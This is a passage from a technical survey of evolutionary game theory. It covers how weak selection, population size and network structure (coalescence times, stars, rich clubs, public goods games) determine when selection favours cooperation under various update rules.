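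For other two-player games, the weak-selection condition is again R + S > T + P. The deviation from one half is twice as large as under aspiration dynamics, because a player compares the two actions directly. Under aspiration dynamics, a player learns about the other action only by switching to it.

### An upper bound on cooperation under copying

Foster and colleagues proved an upper limit on cooperation for Moran and Fermi updating. The limit applies to well-mixed populations, even if every player has a different payoff function.

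The long-run share of cooperators is at most one half if each defector earns more than each cooperator in every mixed population and the update rule meets certain conditions. The chance of adopting an action must depend only on current payoffs. It must not fall when players using that action earn more, or rise when players using the other action earn more. The rule must have no built-in preference for either action, and mutation must be equally likely in both directions.

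The proof compares the process with neutral drift. Suppose everyone in any mixed population received the payoff of its worst-paid defector. This would raise every cooperator's payoff and no defector's, so cooperation would be more likely to spread at the next step. All payoffs would then be equal, making the process neutral. Neutral drift is therefore at least as favourable to cooperation as the real process from any given population.

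This one-step result extends to the long run. If everyone who cooperates in one population under neutral drift also cooperates in a second such population, this stays true as long as both use the same random draws for who updates, whom they copy and what mutations occur. A neutral population that starts in the same state as the real one can therefore stay at least as cooperative at every step. Neutral drift with unbiased mutation favors neither action, so cooperation averages one half in the long run, and the real process cannot average more than that.

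The payoff assumption can fail when some players have a large independent income, because a rich cooperator may then earn more than a poor defector. In that case the theorem no longer applies. The assumption holds in Foster and colleagues' public goods game, where each of the N players can contribute a different amount a and the group multiplies the total by a factor F before sharing it equally. All players receive the same share and only cooperators contribute, so every defector earns more than every cooperator.

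This remains true when F exceeds N, even though contributing then raises the contributor's own payoff. With two players, F = 3 and contributions of 1, a player gains 0.5 by contributing, whatever the other does. But when only one contributes, the contributor earns 0.5 and the other 1.5. With β = 1, the players contribute only 27 percent of the time in the Fermi process with rare mutations, compared with 62 percent under introspection dynamics. Copying leads to a worse outcome because contributors compare themselves with someone who benefits from their contribution without contributing.

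Foster and colleagues calculated long-run cooperation exactly for groups of two to eight players over a wide range of parameters. They used 28,000 parameter sets for each rule except aspiration dynamics, for which they used 280,000. The shares of parameter sets with cooperation above one half were

| Update rule | F below N | F above N |
|---|---|---|
| Moran | 0% | 0% |
| Fermi | 0% | 0% |
| Introspection | 0% | 90% |
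| Aspiration | 0% | 90% |

For introspection and aspiration, the remaining 10 percent matches the share of parameter sets with β = 0, where players choose at random. None of the four rules raises cooperation above one half when F is below N, where contributing lowers the individual's own payoff. Avoiding copying therefore removes an obstacle to mutually profitable behaviour but does not resolve the social dilemma.

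These percentages count how often a rule exceeds the bound, without showing by how much. For introspection dynamics there is an exact formula. If μ is the probability of mutating to each action, a player who can contribute a does so with long-run probability

μ + (1 − 2μ)/(1 + exp(−βa(F/N − 1))).

With F 30 percent above N, β = 2 and μ = 0.05, the probability is 63 percent for a player who can contribute 1, 74 percent for one who can contribute 2, and 88 percent for one who can contribute 4. The probability cannot exceed 95 percent because mutation continues.

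Aspiration dynamics exceeds the bound by much less in large groups. In simulations with up to 100 players and F 30 percent above N, cooperation was only just above one half, and the margin shrank as the group grew. The target and the shared return both grew with the number of players, so a player's own contribution made little difference to whether the player met the target. Players therefore switched from either action at nearly the same rate.

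Changing F does not affect cooperation in the Fermi process, because everyone receives the same share and it cancels from every payoff difference. Foster and colleagues also mixed players who update by the Moran rule with players who use introspection. When F was above N, enough introspective players could raise cooperation in the whole population above one half, and more were needed when selection in the Moran updates was stronger. When F was below N, introspective players reduced cooperation.

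## 2013–2025: how weak selection must be for the results to hold

Many of the conditions above combine two limits, weak selection and a large population. They do not show how weak selection must be in a population of a given size, or whether the strategy that does better under weak selection still does better when selection is stronger. Researchers studied both questions in detail from 2013 on.

### Two orders of limits

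Sample and Allen compared two orders of taking the weak-selection and large-population limits in the Moran process. If the selection strength w goes to zero first, a result must hold in every large population once w is below a threshold that may depend on the population size N. If N goes to infinity first, the result must hold for every small w once N is above a threshold that may depend on w. The product Nw goes to zero in the first case and to infinity in the second.

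A mutant with a constant fitness advantage s has a fixation probability of about 1/N + s/2 if the weak-selection limit is taken before the large-population limit, and about s if the order is reversed. For s = 0.01, the exact probability is 10.45 percent in a population of 10, where the first formula gives 10.5 percent. In a population of 10,000, it is 0.99 percent, where the second formula gives 1 percent. In both orders, selection favours the mutant whenever s is positive.

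In games, the order can change the answer:

| The first strategy is | If selection vanishes first | If the population grows first |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured over neutrality | R + 2S > T + 2P | S > P and R + S ≥ T + P, or S = P and R > T |
| Favoured over the second strategy | R + S > T + P | R + S > T + P |

The remaining ties go to the first strategy if S > T.

In a coordination game, S is smaller than P, so the top right-hand condition never holds. The one-third law therefore applies only when selection vanishes first. In a coexistence game, the equilibrium x* must be above one third when selection vanishes first, but at least one half in the other order. If one strategy earns more at every frequency, selection favours it in both orders, so cooperation fails in the one-shot donation game.

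One formula accounts for both columns. Let F(x) be the newcomers' payoff advantage Δ added up from frequency 0 to x. For small w and large N, the exact fixation formula becomes

Nρ ≈ 1/∫ exp(−Nw F(x)) dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

When Nw is small, the exponential is nearly linear, and only the average of F matters. This average equals ∫ (1 − x)Δ(x) dx, which gives the one-third law. When Nw is large, any stretch where F is negative makes the integral very large, so F must never fall below zero. In a coordination game, F is negative from the start because newcomers do worse while they are rare.

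Take two conventions with R = 4, P = 1 and S = T = 0. The invasion barrier is 0.2, so the one-third law favours the first convention. The formula gives these values:

| Nw | Fixation probability of one newcomer, relative to 1/N |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.04 |

Selection stops favouring the newcomer when Nw reaches about 12, which means a population of about 1,200 at w = 0.01 or 12,000 at w = 0.001. The first convention remains favoured over the second throughout, because R + S > T + P.

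When the population grows first and the newcomer is favoured, its fixation probability approaches w(S − P), regardless of R and T. In a very large population, the newcomer's strategy is at serious risk of dying out only while it is rare, when its members meet almost only residents. In a coexistence game, surviving this phase only brings the population to the mixture x*. The mixture eventually breaks down by chance, almost always in favour of the strategy with the larger share, so x* has to reach one half.

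### From drift to the replicator equation

Between the two extremes, w can shrink at any rate as the population grows. Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, describe the cases in which w is proportional to 1/N^α:

- If α is between 0 and 1, Nw grows without limit, and the replicator equation describes the large population.
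- If α = 1, Nw stays constant, and selection and drift remain in balance.
- If α is above 1, Nw goes to zero, and drift dominates.

With a million individuals and α = 1/2, w is only 0.001, but Nw is 1,000. So selection can be very weak for each individual and still almost completely determine the direction of change in the population.

The balanced case leads to a diffusion equation. During N² steps of the Moran process, selection changes x by about Nw x(1 − x)Δ(x), while chance adds a variance of 2x(1 − x), if we treat x as roughly constant. Let p(x, t) be the probability density of x, with N² steps as the unit of time. Then

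∂p/∂t = ∂²[x(1 − x)p]/∂x² − Nw × ∂[x(1 − x)Δ(x)p]/∂x.

The first term on the right describes drift, and the second describes selection. When Δ is constant, this is Kimura's equation from population genetics. In *The continuous limit of the Moran process*, Chalub and Souza proved that the finite process converges to an equation of this kind. The integral formula for Nρ above follows from it.

*Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (Morandotti and Orlando, 2025) proves convergence to the replicator equation for any number of strategies. The proof requires w to shrink more slowly than 1/N, and one unit of time to contain about N/w steps. The second condition is needed because selection changes x by an amount proportional to w over N steps, so a visible change takes about N/w steps. If a unit of time contains far fewer steps, x doesn't change in the limit.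 If w shrinks as fast as 1/N, the limit needs additional terms.

A finite-population process can converge to the replicator equation over a fixed time and still have a different eventual outcome. Chalub and Souza asked when a stable mixture in the replicator equation has a counterpart in a large Moran population. Their criterion requires that every starting point leading to the mixture give nearly the same fixation probability, and that this probability stay strictly between 0 and 1 as N grows. Two-player coexistence games fail unless the equilibrium frequency x* is one half, because otherwise the same strategy almost always takes over. For any other x*, a matching finite process requires a game with more players. The criterion does not depend on how long the mixture lasts.

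Space changes the boundaries between these cases. In *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, Cox and Durrett (2015) studied lattices in d ≥ 3 dimensions with opposite faces joined. Selection has no effect in the limit if w is much smaller than 1/N. If w is between 1/N and N^(−2/d), an ordinary differential equation describes the overall frequencies. Above that range, the limit is a partial differential equation, in which frequencies can differ from place to place. With a million individuals in three dimensions, the boundaries are at about w = 0.000001 and w = 0.0001.

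The diffusion equation also becomes inaccurate when selection on each individual is strong. Suppose a newcomer in a population of 20 always earns 1 less than the residents. In the Fermi process, the diffusion equation gives the newcomer's fixation probability to within about 0.1 percent at β = 0.1, but its value is about four times too high at β = 1. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, avoided this error with a method from physics that works directly with the ratio of upward to downward steps. Their calculated fixation probabilities in coordination games and fixation times in coexistence games agreed closely with simulations.

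When selection is strongest, the fittest strategy is always the one that reproduces or that others imitate. Della Rossa, Dercole and Vicini (2017), in *Extreme Selection Unifies Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite and Infinite Populations*, found that the three generic outcomes of the replicator equation then occur in well-mixed populations of any size.

### Two strategies under stronger selection

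In 2013, Wu and colleagues asked whether the ranking of strategies under weak selection holds as selection strengthens. They ranked strategies by their long-run shares when mutations are rare. For two strategies in a two-player game, the ranking is the same at every selection intensity under any imitation process with an increasing copying function g, because Δ(i) + Δ(N − i) is the same for every i, as described earlier.

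With three players Δ can be curved, which breaks the symmetry. Suppose that in a population of four, the first strategy's payoff advantage is 2, −3 and 2 when one, two and three individuals use it. These add up to 1, so weak selection favours the first strategy over the second. Wu and colleagues compared the Fermi function with (1 + erf(x))/2, which has a similar S shape. In this example, the two functions give the first strategy the following long-run shares:

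| β | Fermi function | (1 + erf(x))/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 15% |

The ratio of the two fixation probabilities is the exponential of the sum of h(βΔ(i)) over all mixed states, where h(y) is ln g(y) − ln g(−y). For the Fermi function, h(y) = y, so β only scales the sum. For the other function, h(y) grows roughly as y² when y is large. When β is large, the single disadvantage of 3 therefore outweighs the two advantages of 2, because 3² is more than 2² + 2².

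### Three strategies

With three strategies, the ranking can change even in two-player games with the Fermi function. Let ρ(Y→X) be the probability that a single X-player takes over a population of Y-players. If mutations are rare and all equally likely, the long-run share of X is proportional to

ρ(Y→X)ρ(Z→X) + ρ(Z→Y)ρ(Y→X) + ρ(Y→Z)ρ(Z→X).

The three products represent the ways populations of Y and Z can both lead to X, either directly or one through the other.

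Wang and Durrett (2018), in a paper with the same title as that of Wu and colleagues, analysed this formula for large populations with Nβ held constant. One of their examples is a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs:

| | against rock | against scissors | against paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Scissors | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Paper | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Under weak selection, a strategy's rank depends on the sum of its pairwise comparisons with the other strategies, a rule that Wu and colleagues take from Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008). Here the sum is what a strategy earns against the other two minus what they earn against it. It is 3 for paper, −1 for scissors and −2 for rock, so paper is the most common.

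When Nβ is large, only the winning strategy in each pair has a realistic chance of taking over. Its fixation probability is about β times what it earns against the residents, so the rates are in the ratio 4 for paper replacing rock, 2 for scissors replacing paper and 1 for rock replacing scissors. A strategy's share is proportional to how long it lasts before its replacement arrives. Scissors lasts longest, because rock gains so little from beating it. The full formula gives these shares:

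| Nβ | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 21% | 38% | 41% |
| 2 | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| Very large | 14% | 57% | 29% |

In a population of 10,000, scissors has overtaken paper by the time the selection intensity β reaches 0.0002. Few people would call that strong selection, but the weak-selection ranking already no longer holds for this game. In another of Wang and Durrett's examples, the least common strategy under weak selection becomes the most common when Nβ is large.

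### Punishers, cooperators and defectors

A public goods game with punishment shows how such a change can alter a conclusion about cooperation. Wu and colleagues modeled a population of 100 that plays in random groups of five. Cooperators contribute 1, and the group triples the total and shares it equally. Defectors contribute nothing. Punishers contribute 1 and also pay 0.3 for each defector in the group to impose a fine of 1 on that defector.

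Each pair of strategies can be compared separately:

- A cooperator always earns 0.42 less than a defector.
- Punishers and cooperators earn the same when there are no defectors, so either replaces the other with the neutral probability of 1/100.
- With i punishers among defectors, a punisher's advantage is −1.64 + 0.0525i, which becomes positive at 32 punishers.

Summed over all 99 mixed states, the advantage over defectors is +98 for punishers and −42 for cooperators. The totals are therefore 98 for punishers, −42 for cooperators and 42 − 98 = −56 for defectors. Under weak selection, punishers rank first and defectors last.

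In the Moran process with exponential fitness, which has the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi process, the long-run shares are

| β | Cooperators | Defectors | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 28% | 42% |
| 0.03 | 22% | 31% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 72% | 23% |

Defectors overtake cooperators just above β = 0.01 and overtake punishers just above β = 0.05. At higher selection intensities, the population defects almost all the time. Wu and colleagues found the same shift toward defection with linear fitness.

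Punishers are still more likely to replace defectors than the reverse at every β, but defectors can also take over indirectly. Cooperators can replace punishers by neutral drift, and once nobody punishes, defectors easily replace the cooperators. For punishers to return, their number would have to grow from one to 32 while they earn less than the defectors, which becomes exponentially less likely as β grows. Under weak selection this barrier hardly matters, so the comparison depends mostly on the wide range above 32 where punishers do well.

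### How common are ranking changes?

Wu and colleagues also generated two-player games with random payoffs, two million for each number of strategies. They used the Fermi function to calculate each strategy's long-run share in a population of 30. At least one pair of strategies swapped ranks in more than a quarter of games with three strategies, more than half of those with four and nearly all of those with eight. With five strategies, the average number of swaps already exceeded one. Uniform and normally distributed payoffs gave similar results.

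These figures are easy to overstate. They include a change between any two strategies, even two that are both rare. They also cover every intensity up to the highest the computer could handle, so they do not give the chance of a change at a moderate intensity. Payoffs in real games are also not independent random numbers. In the punishment game, for example, the same few costs and benefits determine every payoff.

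Checking how strategies rank under both weak and strong selection can miss changes in between. Wu and colleagues proved that for any smooth, increasing copying function, any chosen selection intensity and a sufficiently large population, there is a three-strategy game in which two strategies swap ranks at that intensity, even though all three are equally common in the limits of weak and strong selection. Researchers who want to know the ranking at a realistic intensity therefore have to calculate it at that intensity.

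### Is weak selection a realistic assumption?

A common defence of assuming weak selection is that any one game is only a small part of what determines reproductive success. Assaf and Mobilia, whose method does not need the assumption, agree that weak selection is often biologically relevant. The argument is a reasonable one for a small w, but the one-third law and the rankings of several strategies need a small Nw. If a game accounts for one percent of fitness and typical payoff differences are about 1, Nw is 0.5 in a population of 50 and 100 in a population of 10,000. The defence therefore works best for small populations, or for behaviours that have an extremely small effect on fitness.

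Cultural evolution often takes place in small groups, so N is small, but people may respond strongly to payoffs. In the experiment with 400 students, selection was too strong for the first-order formulas to hold even in groups of 16.

The main results depend on the assumption to different degrees:

| Result | Intensity of selection required |
|---|---|
| Cooperation fails in the one-shot donation game in a well-mixed population | Any |
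| R + S > T + P decides between two strategies in a large well-mixed population | Any under imitation or exponential fitness, small w under linear fitness |
| The one-third law | Small Nw |
| Weak-selection rankings of three or more strategies | Small Nw or Nβ |
| b/c > k on regular networks | Derived with selection vanishing first |

The weak-selection limit is hardest to replace on networks. Sample and Allen note that computing fixation probabilities on arbitrary networks without it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Simulations can cover particular cases, but their results do not always match the limit. According to Wu and colleagues, weak selection fails to predict that a lattice can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game. Several studies have also found that the ranking of strategies on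 a network can change with the intensity of selection, even with only two strategies and two-player games.

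## 2017–2026: exact conditions for any network, for groups and for changing networks

The exact threshold that Taylor and colleagues derived in 2007 applies only to networks in which everyone occupies the same kind of position. In most social networks, some people have many more contacts than others. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, which *Nature* published in 2017, removed this restriction. Their weak-selection condition covers any connected network with two-way links, and the links may differ in strength. Under the death-birth rule, selection favours cooperation in the donation game if

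b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁),

provided that t₃ is greater than t₁. Each of the three numbers is an average coalescence time, which measures how far back two individuals have to trace their ancestry before they reach a common ancestor. The subscript is the number of steps between the two individuals on a random walk through the network.

In this model, an individual's payoff is the average, not the total, of its payoffs from games with its neighbours. Using the average only rescales the intensity of selection w on a regular network, but it can change the outcome on an irregular one.

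### Ancestry as a pair of random walks

Under the death-birth rule without selection, a random neighbour's offspring fills each vacancy. Going backwards in time, a lineage therefore moves to a random neighbour at each birth. Two lineages behave like two people wandering through the network, one step at a time, until they meet. Let τ(i, j) be the expected number of steps that the two take in total, starting from i and j. The most recent birth is equally likely to be on either lineage, so

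τ(i, j) = 1 + ½ × [average of τ(l, j) over the neighbours l of i] + ½ × [average of τ(i, l) over the neighbours l of j],

and τ(i, i) = 0. There is one such equation for each pair of individuals. If links differ in strength, a lineage follows each link with probability proportional to its strength.

For four individuals in a row, the solution is

| Pair | Coalescence time |
|---|---|
| An end and its neighbour | 15/7 ≈ 2.14 |
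| The two in the middle | 23/7 ≈ 3.29 |
| Two places apart | 32/7 ≈ 4.57 |
| The two ends | 39/7 ≈ 5.57 |

The values t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average coalescence times between the two ends of random walks of one, two and three steps, starting from an individual chosen with probability proportional to its number of neighbours. In the row of four, t₁ = 53/21, t₂ = 32/21 and t₃ = 61/21. The threshold is t₂/(t₃ − t₁) = 32/(61 − 53) = 4, so b must be more than four times c. The row of four is the only connected network of four or fewer individuals on which selection can favour cooperation.

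### Deriving the condition

On an irregular network, individuals differ in their prospects even when payoffs have no effect, because those with more neighbours have more vacancies to compete for. Population geneticists call an individual's expected contribution to the distant future its reproductive value. Under the death-birth rule, it is proportional to the individual's number of neighbours, k. We can check this by giving every place a weight equal to its k. In one step, individual i dies with probability 1/N, losing a weight of kᵢ, so its expected loss is kᵢ/N. Each neighbour j also dies with probability 1/N, and i then fills the place with probability 1/kⱼ, gaining a weight of kⱼ. The expected gain from each neighbour is therefore 1/N, and the total over i's kᵢ neighbours is kᵢ/N, which equals the expected loss.

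Payoffs disturb this balance slightly. When j dies, i's chance of filling the place changes in proportion to w times the difference between i's payoff and the average payoff of j's neighbours. Over all the places i can fill, this amounts to comparing i's payoff with that of a random individual two steps away. The fixation probability of a single cooperator is 1/N plus the sum of these small advantages over the whole invasion. To first order in w, we can calculate that sum as if the invasion were neutral.

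We therefore need to know how long i cooperates while j defects in a neutral invasion. This happens only while their lineages have not met since the invasion began and i's lineage leads back to the original cooperator. The cooperator appeared in a random place, so the second condition holds with probability 1/N. A birth occurs on one of the two lineages once every N/2 steps on average, so the lineages take (N/2) × τ(i, j) steps to meet. Multiplying this by 1/N gives the time we need, τ(i, j)/2 steps.

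Now compare a cooperator with a competitor two steps away. The competitor defects for t₂/2 steps, during which only the cooperator pays c. The cooperator's own neighbour defects for t₁/2 steps, and the competitor's neighbour, who is three steps from the cooperator, defects for t₃/2 steps. The cooperator therefore receives b for an extra (t₃ − t₁)/2 steps. The result is

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/2N) × [b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂].

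For a single defector the correction has the opposite sign, so in this game the two standards of success agree on every network.

### Regular networks and pairwise comparison

If nobody is linked to themselves, t₂ is always t₁ − 1. On a regular network, the three times equal the separations that Taylor and colleagues used,

t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N − 3 + N/k,

and they give the same threshold, k(N − 2)/(N − 2k). Yu-Ting Chen proved in 2013 that this threshold holds for every regular network, including those whose members could not swap places without changing the pattern of links.

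Under pairwise comparison, the competitor is a direct neighbour, so every distance in the argument is one step shorter. The general condition in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* then becomes b(t₂ − t₁) > ct₁ for the donation game. Since t₂ − t₁ is −1, this is

−b − ct₁ > 0,

which never holds. On a regular network it is the expression −b − c(N − 1) from 2004. With averaged payoffs, an irregular network does not help either.

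### Stars, joined stars and close pairs

On a star with a central hub and n leaves, the equations give (3n − 1)/(n + 1) for the hub and a leaf, and 4n/(n + 1) for two leaves. With four leaves, t₁ is 2.2, t₂ is 1.2 and t₃ is 2.2. One step and three steps both lead from the hub to a leaf or from a leaf to the hub, so t₁ and t₃ are equal on any star, and no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. Only the leaves compete with each other, for the hub's place, and they all receive the same help from the hub, so the benefits cancel and the costs remain.

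Joining two stars by a link between their hubs changes this result. With four leaves on each star, selection favours cooperation if b/c is above 2.93. As the number of leaves grows, t₁, t₂ and t₃ approach 6, 5 and 8, and the threshold falls to 5/2. This happens because each star usually becomes uniform before the other star's strategy displaces its own. If one star cooperates and the other defects, cooperators have the advantage whichever hub dies. When the defecting hub dies, the cooperating hub, which earns almost b − c, competes with leaves that earn nothing. When the cooperating hub dies, its leaves earn b − c and compete with a defecting hub that earns almost nothing.

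Allen and colleagues call such changes graph surgery. Linking the leaves of a single large star in pairs also makes cooperation possible, but only above a benefit-to-cost ratio of 8. Joining all the hubs of many large stars to one another lowers the threshold to 3/2. This is less than the network's average number of neighbours, which is 2, so the average is not even a lower limit for the threshold.

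Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. For a large network in which no individual has too much influence, the threshold is the reciprocal of the probability that a neighbour someone picks would pick them in return. With five equal links per person, this probability is 1/5 and the threshold is 5. If one of each person's five links is ten times as strong as each of the others, the threshold is 14²/(10² + 4), or about 1.88.

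The same pattern appears in a population divided into equal groups, with links between all members of a group and extremely weak links between groups. For n groups, the threshold approaches (N − 2)(N − n)/(Nn − 2N + 2n). Forty individuals can form groups in several ways:

| Division | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 groups of 20 | 361 |
| 4 groups of 10 | 15.5 |
| 10 groups of 4 | 3.35 |
| 20 pairs | 1 |

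In the last case, selection favours almost any help that gives the recipient more than the helper loses. But these are limits for vanishingly weak links between groups, so a strategy would take an extremely long time to spread through the whole population.

### Negative thresholds and spite

If t₃ is smaller than t₁, the threshold is negative. The condition b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂ then fails for every positive b but holds if b is negative enough. A negative b describes spite, in which an individual bears a cost c to harm its neighbours. On the complete network the threshold is −(N − 1). In a population of ten, selection therefore favours spite if the total harm is more than nine times the cost, because each of the nine competitors then loses more than the spiteful individual does.

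Negative thresholds are common on small or densely connected networks. Of the 112 connected networks with six members, 43 have a positive threshold, 65 a negative one and four an infinite one. Some of these networks have the same list of neighbour counts but different thresholds, so no formula based on those counts alone can be exact. Of 1.3 million random networks with 100 to 150 members, 71 percent had a positive threshold.

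### Any starting state and many update rules

McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, extended the method to other update rules and to any initial arrangement of cooperators and defectors. Their theorem is

ρ ≈ x̂ + w × Σ E[D(t)], with t running from 0 upwards.

Here x̂ is the cooperators' initial share of the population, with each individual weighted by reproductive value. D(t) is the first-order effect of payoffs on that weighted share at step t, and E is the average under neutral drift. This generalises the calculation that Lessard used for well-mixed populations, where everyone has the same reproductive value.

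The theorem requires a population of fixed size and structure in which at least one individual's descendants can take over. Without selection, strategies must not affect who replaces whom. The replacement probabilities must change smoothly with w, which rules out copying only those who earn more. The Moran process, the Wright–Fisher process and all the usual copying rules on networks can meet these conditions. Aspiration rules cannot, because they do not involve copying.

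Reproductive value depends on the update rule. Under the death-birth rule, a neutral mutant on a star with four leaves takes over with probability 1/2 if it starts in the hub and 1/8 if it starts in a particular leaf. Under the birth-death rule, reproductive value is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours, so the probabilities become 1/17 for the hub and 4/17 for a particular leaf. The hub's probability is low because four leaves keep sending offspring into it. The average over all five places is 1/5 under both rules, so comparing a cooperator's fixation probability with 1/N makes sense only if the first cooperator is equally likely to appear anywhere. If the starting place is known, the fixation probability should be compared with that place's reproductive value.

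On regular networks, the theorem gives an explicit formula for any starting arrangement of cooperators under the death-birth rule. On a ring of 20, a single cooperator does better than under neutral drift if b/c exceeds 2.25. The threshold is 2.19 for two adjacent cooperators and 2.27 for two that are far apart. Adjacent cooperators have the lower threshold because they exchange benefits from the first step, but on a ring the gain is small.

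McAvoy and Allen also warn against ranking networks by their thresholds alone. In their example of two irregular networks with 50 members each, with b = 10 and c = 1, weak selection favours cooperation on both networks but raises its fixation probability more on the one with the higher threshold. A threshold marks where selection starts to favour cooperation, not how fast this effect grows beyond that point.

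### The cost of an exact answer

A network of 100 individuals has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements of cooperators and defectors, about 10³⁰. Without weak selection, the fixation probability generally depends on all of them. Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak proved in 2015 that no efficient method can decide which strategy selection favours on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Weak selection avoids this difficulty because, to first order, we can trace ancestry as if the game had no effect on it. For the donation game on 100 individuals, we need only 4,950 coalescence times, one for each pair.

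The cost grows with the complexity of the game. In the donation game, each player's strategy makes a separate contribution to payoffs, so pairs of individuals suffice. In other two-player games, a payoff can depend on the combination of two strategies, and the fixation probability then requires triples, of which 100 individuals form 161,700. The number of operations grows as N⁶ for pairs and N⁹ for triples with the standard method of solving equations. Comparing two strategies in a two-player game is cheaper, since the structure coefficient follows from pairs alone:

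σ = (t₂ + t₃ − t₁)/(t₁ + t₂ − t₃).

In practice, most people are linked to only a few others, so most coefficients in the equations are zero, and approximate methods exploit this. On a 2011 laptop, Allen and colleagues solved a network of 1,000 individuals with four neighbours each on average in 12 seconds. They used a computing cluster for three larger networks:

| Network | Members | Average number of neighbours | b/c must exceed | Time |
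|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 | 3.5 hours |
| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 25 minutes |
| Co-authors in general relativity | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 23 hours |

The Framingham network requires almost 14 million equations. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* reports that the largest population anyone had solved by 2026 was about 5,000, while an ordinary laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000 individuals. However, estimating a very small change in a fixation probability by simulation takes many runs. Allen and colleagues used 500,000 runs for each setting when they tested their thresholds on networks of about 100 individuals. Their predictions remained accurate when cooperating lowered fitness by 2.5 percent.

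### When the rich receive most of the benefit

On an irregular network, we also have to specify whether a cooperator with many neighbours gives more in total than one with few. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, compare three possibilities for a cooperator with k neighbours:

| Kind of good | Cooperator pays | Each neighbour receives |
|---|---|---|
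| Benefit and cost both grow with k | ck | b |
| Benefit and cost both fixed | c | b/k |
| Benefit grows with k, cost fixed | c | b |

With the first kind of good, the game is the donation game with payoffs summed over neighbours. A fixed amount of blood donated for several patients is an example of the second kind. A public park maintained by one person is an example of the third, since one visitor's enjoyment does not reduce another's.

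The condition for cooperation again follows from pairwise coalescence times. Under pairwise comparison, selection never favours any of the three goods on a regular network, but it can favour all of them on irregular ones. One example is a "rich club", where central members are linked to everyone and peripheral members are linked only to the centre. With six central members and a growing periphery, the threshold approaches 23 for the first kind of good and zero for the other two.

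A threshold below 1 means that selection can favour a good whose benefit, b, is less than its cost, c. For the second kind, the threshold is 3.56 with 94 peripheral members and 0.28 with 1,000. If everyone cooperates in the larger population, with b = 0.5 and c = 1, each central member earns about 82, each peripheral member loses almost 1, and the population as a whole loses 503.

Selection favours this outcome because people copy those who earn more, regardless of where the earnings come from. People on the periphery tend to copy the central members, so the centre grows rich from their contributions if it cooperates and receives little if it defects. Cooperation therefore makes the most visible role models successful, even though it makes nearly everyone who imitates them poorer.

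This cannot happen with the first kind of good. McAvoy and colleagues proved that its threshold is never between 0 and 1, so selection favours it only if b exceeds c, and even the poorest members then gain when everyone cooperates. The result also depends on the update rule. Under the death-birth rule, only the second kind has a positive threshold in a rich club with more than one central member and a large enough periphery.

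### Public goods on any network

In the games so far, a cooperator gives to each neighbour separately. Wang and Su (2024), in *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, study players who interact in overlapping groups. Each player organises a group with all its neighbours and also belongs to every group that a neighbour organises. Each group plays the usual public goods game, with contributions of c and a multiplication factor of r, and a player's payoff is the average over all its groups.

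Because shares are linear in contributions, pairwise coalescence times are again enough. Let i and j be the ends of a two-step walk, chosen as before. Pick one of i's groups at random, then a random member l of that group, who may be i. Let Υ₂ be the average of τ(j, l) − τ(i, l), which measures how much more closely i is related to the people in its groups than its competitor j is. Under the death-birth rule, selection favours cooperation if

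r > t₂/Υ₂.

For pairwise comparison, the walk has one step and the condition is r > t₁/Υ₁.

On a star, two leaves compete for the hub's place. Both belong to the hub's group, so they receive the same share from it. Each leaf also has a group of two with the hub, which returns half of what the leaf's contribution produces. A cooperating leaf contributes 2c in total to its two groups and receives rc/2 more than a defecting leaf, so it earns more than the defector if r exceeds 4. Under the death-birth rule, this threshold is exact for a star of any size.

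Wang and Su contrast this result with the donation game, in which a star cannot support cooperation at all. The comparison is less favourable to the star than it seems, because in a public goods game contributing becomes profitable for the contributor once r is high enough. For large networks the thresholds are

| Network | Death-birth | Pairwise comparison | Contributing pays for the contributor if r exceeds |
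|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, 4 neighbours | 3.57 | 5 | 5 |
| Lattice, 8 neighbours | 5.79 | 9 | 9 |
| Star | 4 | 4 | 4 for a leaf, 2 for the hub |
| Two stars joined by their hubs | 1.82 | 2.67 | 4 for a leaf, 2 for a hub |

On the star, selection favours contributing only when it raises every contributor's own payoff, so there is no longer a social dilemma. The same is true on the lattices under pairwise comparison. Under the death-birth rule, however, selection on the lattices can favour contributions that lower the contributor's own payoff. It can also do so on the joined stars, where contributing lowers the payoff of both leaves and hubs for any r between 1.82 and 2.

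In this game, triangles make groups overlap more, so a contribution is more likely to reach the same people through several groups. In random networks with 100 members, more triangles lowered the threshold under the death-birth rule but made little difference under pairwise comparison.

### Cooperation and equality

If payoffs are totals instead of averages, the threshold for two large joined stars falls to r > 1 under the death-birth rule. Selection then favours every contribution that produces more than it costs. But with 100 leaves on each star, a hub belongs to 102 groups and a leaf to two, so a hub earns 51 times as much as a leaf when everyone contributes. With averaged payoffs, everyone would earn the same, but cooperation would need a higher r.

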